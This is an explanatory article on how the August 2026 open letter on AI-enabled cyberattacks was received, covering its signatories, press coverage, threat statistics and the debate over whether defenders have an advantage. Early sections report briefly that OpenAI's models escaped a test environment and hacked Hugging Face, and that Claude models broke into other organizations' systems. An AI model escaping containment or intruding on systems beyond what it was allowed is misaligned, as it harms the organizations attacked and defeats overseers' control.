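# Reception and criticism of the August 2026 open letter on AI and cyber defense

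## What the letter said, who signed it and how it was first reported

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, on its website. More than 100 organizations signed it, including the rival AI developers Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would spread within months and asked companies and governments to strengthen their defenses before then.

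The worry behind the letter is that AI can help attackers as well as defenders find flaws in software. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Finding them used to take skilled people a lot of time, but AI models can now do part of that work. A hospital's security team can use a model to find and fix a flaw, and a criminal can use a similar model to find the same flaw and break in.

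Two terms recur in the debate. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the most capable AI models. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions on computers with little human direction, such as searching a network for weak points and then logging in with a stolen password. Agents were already in the news when the letter came out because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models.

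### The forecast and the "defenders' window"

The letter is roughly 700 words long. The signatories begin by predicting that AI-enabled attacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months". The only cause they give is that models "around the world" are becoming more capable. They say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure that powers the internet are at risk. Systems like these, which society depends on, are usually called critical infrastructure.

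The signatories cite no incidents or data to support their forecast. They also give no numbers and don't define "far more widespread", so it will be hard to tell later whether the forecast was right.

The signatories also write of a "defenders' window", without defining it. The fullest explanation is in a blog post by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, *The Defender's Window*, from the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

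- Earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its strongest cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts.
- Other companies have since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best.
- Defenders therefore have a short period in which they can use AI to find and fix old weaknesses before attackers exploit them widely.

The window in this sense is a head start. Brockman also makes the more ambitious claim that AI may permanently shift the economics of security in defenders' favor. The letter expresses a milder version of this hope, that organizations can use the window to make the digital world "much more secure" if they act decisively.

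### Three principles and four lists of requests

The signatories propose three principles:

- Security as it stands won't be enough. Old bugs, excessive permissions, badly configured systems, unpatched software and weak login checks have left systems exposed, and security teams have long been short of money and people, especially in critical infrastructure.
- More defenders should have AI with cyber skills. The argument is that AI makes specialist skills cheaper and that an organization which shares a verified fix protects many others.
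- The response has to be collective and global. The signatories add that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", since no single company should control the future. This is a slightly surprising thing to find in a warning about attacks.

After these come requests to four groups, and this is where most of the practical content is.

**Every organization**, the signatories say, should have its leaders treat cyber defense as urgently as an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations. It should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work. This process, called remediation, usually means installing a patch, a software update that corrects the flaw. If patching a system would interrupt an essential service, the signatories recommend compensating controls, which are protections around the system, such as cutting it off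 from the network. They also want higher standards for the software that organizations buy or build, including code written by AI, and they suggest using cheaper AI models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

The signatories say **cybersecurity companies and technology partners** should test defenses continuously against the best AI attack capabilities, and make AI-powered defense usable for critical infrastructure operators, with hands-on help. They should also work with the manufacturers and integrators who supply those operators, so that patches and interim guidance reach the operators. This is the only part of the letter where the signatories suggest measures of progress: how many organizations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. They set no targets for these measures.

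The letter says governments should coordinate defense at every level, improve how they and industry share information about threats, and fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget. It says they should also help hospitals, water utilities and local governments get defensive AI and authorized testing, expand trusted access programs faster, and "impose costs on attackers", though it doesn't specify which costs.

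The signatories ask **frontier AI companies** to provide "responsible model access", funding, training and hands-on support, above all to defenders with few resources. They want the companies to build tools for monitoring AI systems, and to make sure people can trace an agent's actions and hold someone accountable for them. They also ask the companies to invest in authorized testing and the private disclosure of flaws, and to share credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

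A trusted access program gives vetted defenders AI models with stronger cyber abilities than those available to the public. Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing. According to CBS News, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public and shared it with a group of large companies so they could harden their own systems before hackers obtained anything similar. OpenAI has a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Brockman advises security teams to apply to it for help with work such as incident response and malware analysis. The AI companies run these programs themselves, so it isn't obvious what a government would do to expand them, and the signatories don't explain.

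### Who signed, and who didn't

The list covers far more than the AI industry. Alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft it includes:

- AI companies such as Hugging Face and Perplexity
- cloud providers, among them Amazon Web Services and Oracle
- security vendors, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the telecoms companies Deutsche Telekom, Lumen and Cape
- banks (Citi, Capital One, U.S. Bank and BBVA) and payment firms (Visa, Mastercard and Fiserv)

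There are also insurers, consultancies, a carmaker (General Motors) and at least one nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security.

The number of signatories grew after publication, so "more than 100" is right for the first day and "more than 150" for early September. The security blog flyingpenguin counted 116 on 27 August, and the headline of International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026) had the same figure the next morning. Later on 28 August, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reported over 120, and SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130. An early copy of the list has 128 names. By 29 August, OpenAI had added a note to the page inviting more organizations to sign, subject to its approval. About a week after publication, OpenAI's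 *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gave the number as more than 150 organizations, a figure that also appears in TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

The list of 128 signatories does not include the large AI developers Meta, xAI and Mistral, which is French. Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase are also not on the list, although all three take part in Project Glasswing. The list includes no hospitals, water utilities or governments.

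flyingpenguin made the most of these gaps. Its author sorted the first 116 names by sector and compared them with the letter's stated priorities. Water, energy and healthcare had no signatories at all. Nor did the specialist firms that protect operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and production lines. By contrast, security vendors and AI startups had signed in large numbers. The author could verify 108 of the names, and 87 of those were American, which is about 80% for a letter that calls for a global response. Six came from the European Union and none from China, India, Africa or Latin America.

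Most of this is still true of the longer list, but two of the blog's claims go too far. The first, that nobody signed from any of the three sectors named as at risk, is true of hospitals and water but wrong for internet infrastructure. Deutsche Telekom, Lumen, Cloudflare and Akamai all signed, and they appear in the blog's own table. The second is the suggestion that companies such as Apple and Nvidia "declined" to endorse the letter. There is no evidence of whom OpenAI asked, and the list was clearly not final on the first day, since it grew by dozens of names in a week.

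The telecoms signatories also help explain why OpenAI later included "critical infrastructure" among its supporters' sectors. The description is fair if the term covers networks. Judging by the August list, though, it would mislead anyone who took it to mean the hospitals and water plants in the letter's opening lines.

### The first reports

The news spread over a single afternoon. In US Eastern time, the order was roughly this:

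- 1:00 pm, 27 August: Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Sam Sabin's story, which also carried the title *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, is the earliest of these reports. Sabin summarized the requests and noted that the signatories had made no commitments.
- 2:29 pm: CyberScoop, a security news site, with a report by Otto (2026), *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*. It led on the call for a surge and the narrow window.
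- 2:30 pm: Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, which pointed out that Hugging Face had signed a letter led by the company whose models had hacked it.
- 3:58 pm: CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, by Megan Cerullo.
- 7:27 pm (time of last update): SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), which included comments from two security executives, one of them openly skeptical.

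The German broadcaster DW also reported on the letter on 27 August, in Crellin's (2026) *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, which credits the news agencies AFP and Reuters. On 28 August, The Irish Times reprinted The New York Times' report as *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

CBS News framed the story as developers warning about their own technology. Cerullo opens by writing that the makers of the most powerful AI tools are warning that "their technology" may soon be used to attack companies and institutions. That reading is reasonable but sharper than the letter, in which the signatories write about models "around the world" and never mention their own as a source of danger. Cerullo also attributes the warning to the "leaders" of the companies, while the list of signatories names only organizations. The headline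 and opening draw only on the letter and include no critics. Some listings date the story to September because a search index picked up the page again on 10 September, but the article is dated 27 August.

DW and The New York Times gave more weight to the AI companies' troubles with their own models. Crellin opened with models that had escaped their test environments, and reported that Anthropic, after checking its own records, had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into other organizations' systems. Crellin also noted, as the letter did not, that OpenAI was not alone in its forecast. In June the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly warned that new AI models were transforming attack and defense over months rather than years. The New York Times presented the letter as a sign that major companies feared both AI's hacking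 abilities and the possibility that AI labs can't fully control their models.

### Did OpenAI change the text?

Two of the first-day reports describe a request that isn't in the letter. Axios reported a call for frontier AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models "during major cyber incidents". SiliconANGLE listed "support during live incidents" among the requests to AI developers. Neither phrase appears in copies of the letter saved on 27 and 29 August, which have identical wording apart from the sign-up note.

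If OpenAI revised the published text, it probably did so within the first hour and a half. The passages Fox Business quoted at 2:30 pm match the saved copies. Fox Business's paraphrase of the requests to frontier AI companies also follows the saved wording item by item and doesn't mention incidents.

Another sign of an earlier draft is that SiliconANGLE described the list of requests to frontier AI developers as the longest of the four. In the saved copies it is the shortest, at about 65 words, compared with about 100 for governments. The most likely explanation seems to be that some reporters received a longer version before publication and OpenAI then cut it, but this is a guess. No saved copy of the letter contains the incident clause, and SiliconANGLE's reporter, who had read the Axios story, may have taken it from there.

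The missing clause would have mattered because "responsible model access" can mean almost anything, but a hospital under attack could tell whether an AI company had given it access to a model that day.

Over the following days and weeks, some people supported the letter's warning. Others doubted that defenders hold an advantage or that AI companies can control their own models, complained that the signatories had committed themselves to nothing, or charged that many of the signatories stood to profit from the alarm.

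## The case for the letter and the evidence that attacks are growing

The letter's supporters mostly argued that security was already bad and that AI makes old weaknesses easier to exploit. That's a fairly modest claim, and a good deal of evidence supports it. The signatories' prediction that attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months is harder to support, because the main threat reports from the autumn of 2026 mostly describe the period before the letter came out.

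### Why supporters backed the letter

Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks spoke of a "generational shift". His company sells firewalls, cloud security and monitoring software, and in August it announced that it would use OpenAI's models inside its customers' systems, as SiliconANGLE reported. Rubin's phrase is hard to test, but on a generous reading it means that AI changes how fast and how cheaply everyone in security can work, so buying one more product of the old kind won't be enough.

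John Doyle of Cape argued that telecom security was already failing. Cape markets its mobile phone service on privacy and security, so the big carriers' weaknesses are part of its sales pitch. Still, Doyle's argument has the advantage over Rubin's of not depending on the forecast. If phone networks can't keep out the attackers they have now, they need fixing whether or not AI brings more.

The fullest statement came from Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, many of them small and medium-sized businesses. In a post under the same title as the letter, Sophos gave roughly these reasons for signing:

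- Old flaws, badly configured systems and excessive permissions leave organizations exposed, and AI can help attackers find all of these faster.
- A powerful model does little for defense if only a few specialist organizations can use it safely. Smaller organizations face the same attackers without the money or the staff.
- Finding a weakness has limited value until someone fixes it and confirms that the risk has gone down.
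- Security companies should share research, so that others can test their claims about AI. Sophos gave the example of a dataset of 20 million files for malware research, which it released with the company ReversingLabs in 2020.

The second and third reasons are good, but they are also reasons to buy from Sophos, which sells AI-based protection to organizations without in-house specialists. The post also promotes its product, Sophos Fusion. Sophos takes part in OpenAI's Daybreak program and Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

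In its post, Sophos praises the letter for asking organizations to expand automation carefully and to keep people responsible for consequential decisions, but the published letter contains neither request. The closest passage is a request that frontier AI companies make agents' identities "traceable and accountable", which is about working out afterwards which agent did what. Sophos may have summarized loosely. But its account is the third, after those of Axios and SiliconANGLE, to include something missing from the saved copies of the letter, which makes it slightly more likely that OpenAI circulated a longer draft and then cut it.

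### The argument from cost

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SiliconANGLE that the signatories were conceding that AI is lowering the cost of attacks faster than most organizations can fix their old weaknesses. She argued that AI can cause serious trouble without inventing new techniques, because agents can find flaws people missed, scout networks automatically and chain known methods together at machine speed.

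The economic reasoning behind this goes roughly like this:

- An attacker goes after a target when the likely payoff is larger than the cost in time and skilled work.
- AI lowers the cost, even if it only repeats what skilled people could do before.
- Targets that weren't worth the trouble, such as a small water utility running old software, become worth attacking.
- The number of attacks can therefore go up a lot without anyone inventing a new kind.

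Kelley added that attackers can now also target a company's own AI agents. This is plausible, though Noma has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security for AI agents.

People with nothing to sell have made the same argument about cost. Richard Horne runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that Horne attributed the danger to flaws that organizations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Horne said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

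The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face is the best demonstration that AI can do this kind of work. Brockman wrote that the agents got into another company's live systems without human direction. They did it by combining previously unknown flaws with account passwords that had leaked online. Kelley describes this same combination, and it worked against a company with competent engineers. But the attacker was a frontier developer's own research system, with far more computing power than most criminals can afford, so the incident is rather weak evidence about what criminals were doing in August.

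### CrowdStrike's 88% and 4%

The most prominent source of evidence about actual attackers at the time was the annual threat hunting report from CrowdStrike, a large security company that also signed the letter. The report came out on 3 August 2026, a little over three weeks before the letter. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a platform that monitors customers' computers for signs of intrusion. The report draws on what the company's threat hunters and analysts saw over the 12 months to 30 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

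CrowdStrike found that when attackers exploit a newly published flaw, they now do so within 48 hours in 88% of cases. But it also found that intrusions overall rose by only about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before.

When researchers find a flaw, someone often publishes a proof of concept, which is working code that shows how to exploit it. Defenders use the code to check their own systems, and attackers can adapt it. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at the attacks it observed from January to June 2026 on flaws with a public proof of concept, and found that 88% took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

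SiliconANGLE's story on the letter turned this into something much stronger, that attackers picked up 88% of all newly public proofs of concept within 48 hours. The difference is large. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 proofs of concept in six months and attackers only ever use 100 of them, 88 within two days. CrowdStrike's measure gives 88%, while the share of all published code that attackers adopted in that time is 8.8%. (The 1,000 and the 100 are invented. CrowdStrike's blog post and press release don't give the real totals.)

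There are other reasons to be careful with the 88%:

- CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether it counted every attack or only the first attack on each flaw. The second seems more likely, because attackers go on using old flaws for years, and a count of every attack should contain many late ones.
- Code published in late June had only a few days to attract attacks before the count closed. This pushes the share of fast attacks up a little.
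- Some early activity is testing. After the disclosure of a Linux flaw on 29 April, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours involved people trying out the public code. A group linked to Belarus was also using the flaw within about 20 hours.
- Neither the blog post nor the press release gives the same percentage for an earlier period, so the number on its own doesn't show a trend.

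CrowdStrike doesn't attribute the speed to frontier AI. It wrote that the pattern "predates the emergence of frontier AI models" and that these models are likely to shorten the times further. The 88% figure is therefore evidence of how little time defenders already had, not of AI's effect, which CrowdStrike only predicts.

The 4% increase may compare two different measures. Earlier editions counted only interactive intrusions, where a person is at the keyboard. This year CrowdStrike added automated attacks, which it says gives a truer picture of how attackers now work. It isn't clear whether CrowdStrike recalculated the previous year in the same way. If it didn't, interactive intrusions grew by less than 4% and may have fallen. For example, if there were 100 interactive intrusions one year and 104 intrusions of both kinds the next, 10 of them automated, interactive intrusions would have dropped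 to 94.

### How both numbers can be right

The 88% figure measures how soon attackers act once they've decided to use a published flaw, while the 4% figure measures how many intrusions CrowdStrike saw in total. Attackers can get faster at using new flaws without there being many more intrusions.

Many intrusions also don't involve a software flaw. CrowdStrike found that intrusions through voice phishing, where the attacker phones an employee and talks them into giving up access, doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Monthly attempts at device code phishing, which tricks people into approving an attacker's login, rose 15-fold in six months. Criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose 171% over the year. The total grew by about 4%, so attackers were probably switching methods, or these methods started from a small base. Quoting only the fast-growing categories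 would overstate the overall growth.

CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. If that's right, it supports "sophisticated" and counts against "far more widespread", at least up to June. It is also somewhat at odds with the argument from cost, which implies more attacks on more targets. The cheap attacks may not have arrived yet, or they may have been hitting small organizations that don't buy CrowdStrike's products. The sectors with the largest increases were academic institutions (17%) and financial services (11%), not hospitals or water utilities.

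The low number deserves some extra trust, since a company that sells protection has little reason to play down growth in attacks. For the same reason, a high figure from February deserves less. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in 2025. That figure covers only the attackers CrowdStrike classes as users of AI, so it doesn't show that attacks overall nearly doubled. If an established group starts using a chatbot to write its phishing emails, all its operations may then count as AI-enabled. If every group did this, AI-enabled attacks would soar even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. The same announcement gives a more solid figure for speed. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the network, less than the year before.

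In its press release for the August report, CrowdStrike (2026) also wrote that detection leads triggered by AI agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by humans. A lead is a sign of possible trouble that a threat hunter has to check. According to the company's blog post, AI-triggered leads grew faster because customers have widely adopted AI, and their own agents do things that look suspicious. This makes real attacks harder to spot, but the 2.5x figure doesn't mean that AI agents are carrying out 2.5 times as many attacks as people.

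### Warnings from governments

Like the security companies, the Five Eyes agencies had raised the alarm, issuing their joint warning on 22 June, two months before the letter. Martin quotes its sentence on timing: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The five governments' statement is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks the letter's forecast was just marketing, because they gave the same timescale first and weren't selling anything. They also see intelligence that companies don't. But their agencies have some interest in giving warnings, which help to justify budgets. The NCSC's plans include £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. The statement is also still a forecast. It may agree with the letter because the two groups have separate evidence or because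 they've been looking at the same models, and the public can't easily tell which.

The British government ran its own four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, in which AI systems looked for weaknesses in government networks. Officials then extended the pilot to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. An attacker with a similar model and some access could presumably have found many of the same problems.

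In August, five US agencies went further and warned that attackers were already using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens programmable logic controllers in the US, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. These controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The warning came in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which lists energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing among the most targeted sectors. (SiliconANGLE dates the advisory to 18 August, but the press release from the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) is dated 19 August.)

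The advisory supports the letter by showing that attackers are interested in water treatment, one of the three things the signatories named as at risk. The agencies also make Kelley's point about cost in almost the same terms, writing that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools against industrial systems. Attacks on such equipment used to require rare knowledge, which probably protected many badly secured plants.

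The agencies describe reconnaissance and the testing of techniques, not AI attacks on the water supply, and they judge that the likely purpose is to prepare for disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* gives a similar summary and contrasts the activity with confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies don't name the attackers, count the affected sites or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

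Their advice is also conventional. They tell operators to take the controllers off the internet, install patches, tighten access and watch for unusual activity. The attackers rely on known flaws and on devices with default passwords or little protection. This fits the letter's first principle, that old weaknesses are the main problem. However, many plants patch slowly and can't install every patch at once.

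### The forecast's record up to December 2026

By early December the letter was a little over three months old. Microsoft and the NCSC both published large threat reports in that time. Because of the dates, their data can hardly test the forecast, and CrowdStrike's earlier report can't test it at all:

| Report | Published | Period covered | Overlap with the time after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
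| CrowdStrike, threat hunting report | 3 August 2026 | 12 months to 30 June 2026 | None |
| Microsoft, Digital Defense Report | By 2 October 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | None |
| NCSC, Annual Review | 3 November 2026 | 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 | Four days |

Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI is "changing the physics of cybersecurity" by shortening attacks, making sophisticated methods cheaper and letting attackers work faster, on a larger scale and with more autonomy. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported the company's warning that AI had given attackers the advantage over defenders. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, highlighted the automation of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organization's data and demand payment.

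But the full report covers July 2025 through June 2026, according to its introduction (Microsoft, 2026). If the report is right, attackers were already getting faster before the signatories predicted they would. That makes the forecast more plausible, since it only requires an existing trend to continue. The report doesn't show that anything changed after August. Microsoft also signed the letter, so its report isn't an independent check.

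Microsoft's account of how attackers use AI seems to have shifted during the year. In April, its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) described attackers who used AI to do research, write better lures, produce malware and sort through stolen data, but said a human typically still ran the attack. By October the company was emphasizing autonomy and automated ransomware. The difference could reflect a real change in the spring, or just a different emphasis in each document.

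The closest thing to a direct test comes from the UK. The NCSC's annual statistics cover a period that ended on 31 August (NCSC, *Understanding the threat*, 2026), so they include almost none of the months after the letter. But officials also commented in November, about ten weeks after the letter. Horne warned that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in vulnerabilities that companies were finding.

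In November the NCSC, one of the best-informed agencies in the world, was still forecasting roughly what the signatories had forecast in August. If attacks had already become far more widespread in Britain, the agency would have had strong reason to announce it.

The number of flaws that people were finding and fixing had clearly gone up. Horne said that major technology companies were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Linux figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the project gives a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that could conceivably matter for security. The trend is still real, and officials treat it as a sign that the change is under way.

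Each fix in this surge removes a weakness for everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers find that weakness, because they can compare the old code with the new. Attackers often use public exploit code within two days, so the surge could leave organizations that are slow to install patches worse off for a while. The letter's forecast could then come true late, with the attacks following the discoveries by some months.

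The NCSC gives a longer timescale for the worst outcomes. It says criminals or others are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, matching the headline of its press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). This doesn't contradict the letter, since an attack by 2028 could come next month. But a reader of the letter's opening lines could easily expect AI attacks on hospitals and waterworks by the end of the year, which the agency didn't predict.

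### Were the attacks "far more widespread and sophisticated"?

By early December, attacks did not yet seem to be visibly "widespread". British figures give some idea of what a change would look like. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 such incidents in the year to August 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate was still four a week in April 2026 and had held roughly steady since the previous October, although most of the incidents now came from hostile states. So serious incidents in Britain leveled off at a high rate while AI models were getting much better at hacking. CrowdStrike's 4% figure suggests a similar pattern among a different set of victims.

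"Sophisticated" is harder to judge because it can mean several things. If it means speed, CrowdStrike and Microsoft have evidence of faster attacks, mostly from before the letter. If it means that less skilled attackers can now do what used to take experts, the Siemens advisory is a good example. If it means new and ingenious methods, the evidence suggests otherwise. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which patches had been available for some time. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) concludes in its headline that firms still need to sharpen up on basic security.

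None of this refutes the forecast. Three months is a short time, "the coming months" has no end date, and the signatories could reasonably ask for a year. There are also some things that figures of this kind can't show, however long one waits:

- Whether an attacker used AI. A script that a model wrote can look just like one that a person wrote, and a victim usually sees only the result. Published counts of AI-enabled attacks therefore depend heavily on how the company doing the counting classifies attackers.
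- How many attacks nobody has noticed. Intruders can stay hidden for months, so some break-ins from the autumn of 2026 will only come to light in 2027.
- What happens to organizations that don't pay for monitoring. CrowdStrike mostly sees its customers, and the NCSC mostly sees incidents that someone reports. A small clinic or water utility may appear in neither set of figures, and those are the organizations the letter's supporters worry about most.
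- What would have happened without the warnings. If companies fixed their worst flaws because of the letter and others like it, attacks might stay level and the forecast would look wrong when it had actually been useful.

Better evidence should arrive in the second half of 2027. If the NCSC keeps to its calendar, its next annual review will cover September 2026 to August 2027, almost exactly the first year after the letter, and its count can be compared with the 204 incidents from two years earlier. But even a large increase would need careful interpretation, because the number more than doubled in the year to August 2025, before any of the models that prompted the letter existed.

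## The dispute over whether defenders have an advantage

People who agree that AI-enabled attacks will grow still disagree about whether defenders can make much use of the time before that happens. The signatories think they can. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, a company that secures operational technology and connected devices, accepts the technical premise but thinks the optimism is misplaced because fixes in critical infrastructure take far too long. In October 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, gave both sides some evidence.

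### The argument for a defenders' window

The letter itself offers little argument beyond the statement that AI is giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years". With Brockman's explanation added, the full argument seems to be:

1. Old software and badly kept systems contain many weaknesses that nobody has found or had time to deal with.
2. AI finds these weaknesses cheaply, and defenders with the strongest models can start some months before most attackers.
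3. Software makers write fixes, and the owners of the affected systems install them.
4. When attackers get similar models, fewer weaknesses remain for them to find.

Good evidence supports the second step. According to CPPPE's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, published at the University of Maryland, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws on its own, some in decades-old code. The fourth step follows from the third, provided new code doesn't add weaknesses as fast as the old ones disappear.

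The third step depends on how quickly flaws get fixed. If a model finds a thousand flaws in a week and owners take a year to install the fixes, most will still be open when attackers arrive.

The third step has a further problem that the signatories don't discuss. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch, so when many organizations share the software, publishing the patch starts a race between attackers exploiting the flaw and organizations installing the fix. Suppose a manufacturer privately finds a flaw in June and publishes a patch in July, but a water plant doesn't install it until October. The manufacturer's head start does very little for the plant, because attackers have months to use what they learn from the patch.

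The head start is more useful where an organization can fix a weakness without telling anyone, as with excessive permissions or a badly configured server. It also helps with cloud services, where one company can patch for all its customers at once. Several of the weaknesses the signatories list can be fixed privately, which supports their case. Not looking for flaws in shared software wouldn't be safer, since attackers with good enough models would eventually find them before a patch existed.

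### Gallagher's objection

Gallagher told SiliconANGLE that the letter "misses reality" with its idea that defenders have an advantage because they can find and fix old flaws. In operational technology and critical infrastructure, Gallagher said, "the current pace of remediation is glacial."

An office IT department can often update laptops overnight. In a plant, operators first have to negotiate a maintenance window, a planned period when equipment can stop, and coordinate the devices and applications that work together. Then they have to restart everything, and a failed restart can be very expensive. Waiting can therefore be sensible for an individual plant, since it may never be attacked.

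Gallagher has a commercial interest here, because Viakoo sells remediation for these devices and advertises its product as the "action layer" for the flaws that AI finds. Viakoo also claims that OT and connected devices run more than 150,000 distinct operating systems, compared with a handful in ordinary IT. That figure comes from a sales page, but if it is even roughly right, it helps explain why remediation is slow, since no single patch or tool covers much of a plant.

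People who don't sell Viakoo's product have made similar points. *minutes to exploit months to recover*, published in the electricity trade magazine POWER, argues that operators and suppliers have to speed up every step of patching, including writing patches, testing them with real equipment and installing them. It also predicts a glut of unsupported software and firmware this year as companies drop older versions to focus on newer ones. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) raises the same concern in its headline.

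The objection is a little unfair to the letter's wording. The signatories' hope depends on decisive action, including hands-on help for the operators Gallagher has in mind, so they aren't quite claiming that defenders are ahead now. The disagreement is about whether anyone can speed up remediation enough in the months available. Neither Gallagher in these comments nor the signatories gave any patching times.

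### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a plant stops for maintenance every 90 days and installs patches only then. If a flaw and its patch become public at a random point in the cycle, the wait for the next stop averages 45 days. Attackers need two days to start using the flaw, in line with CrowdStrike's 48-hour figure.

The plant wins this race only if its next stop happens to fall within two days, which is a chance of 2 in 90, or about 2%. A compensating control changes the result a lot:

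| What the plant does | Average wait for the patch | Average time attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch at the next stop | 45 days | 43 days |
| Waits 30 days for the equipment supplier to approve the patch, then installs it at the next stop | 75 days | 73 days |
| Cuts the system off from attackers within one day, patches at the next stop | 45 days | None, if the control works |
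| Takes 30 days to cut the system off, patches at the next stop | 45 days | 23 days |

In the third row the plant patches no faster than in the first, but it is safer because attackers can't reach the flaw before it is patched. The signatories recommend blocking access this way, and it's the best reply to Gallagher because it means a plant can patch slowly without being exposed for long. Such controls also suit OT, since a pump controller rarely has any reason to accept connections from the internet.

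The fourth row is less encouraging. Installing the control takes work, and a small utility without security staff may need weeks to do it. The calculation also assumes that the control works perfectly. An attacker who can keep trying different methods may well get past a control that stops nine attempts in ten. That's presumably why the signatories ask organizations to "apply and verify" controls. The August advisory on Siemens controllers suggests that many plants haven't taken the basic step of disconnecting their equipment.

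The example also suggests that defenders who patch slowly might still keep some of their advantage. If attackers are about six months behind, a plant with a 90-day cycle gets two maintenance stops before they catch up, and it could use both to install existing patches for old flaws. That would be an improvement, but the plant would have to handle those stops differently from earlier ones.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

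Less than two months after the letter, the case of two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell tested most of these steps in ordinary IT. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run their own code on a web server.

The story begins in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation is a nonprofit that funds work on the language. That year PHP had its first external security audit in some time, and while a developer was repairing one of the problems the auditors had reported, the developer saw the first signs of one of the two flaws. The security team suspected that attackers could exploit it but found no concrete way. It drafted several fixes, all with drawbacks such as breaking existing software, and couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a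 "structural failure". (Greig's (2026) report for The Record, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, has officials taking no action in 2024, which is harsher than the foundation's own account.)

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cyber models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server through the problem the team had noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The foundation says these reports made the full impact clear. It had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but that scan apparently wasn't enough to show the full impact.

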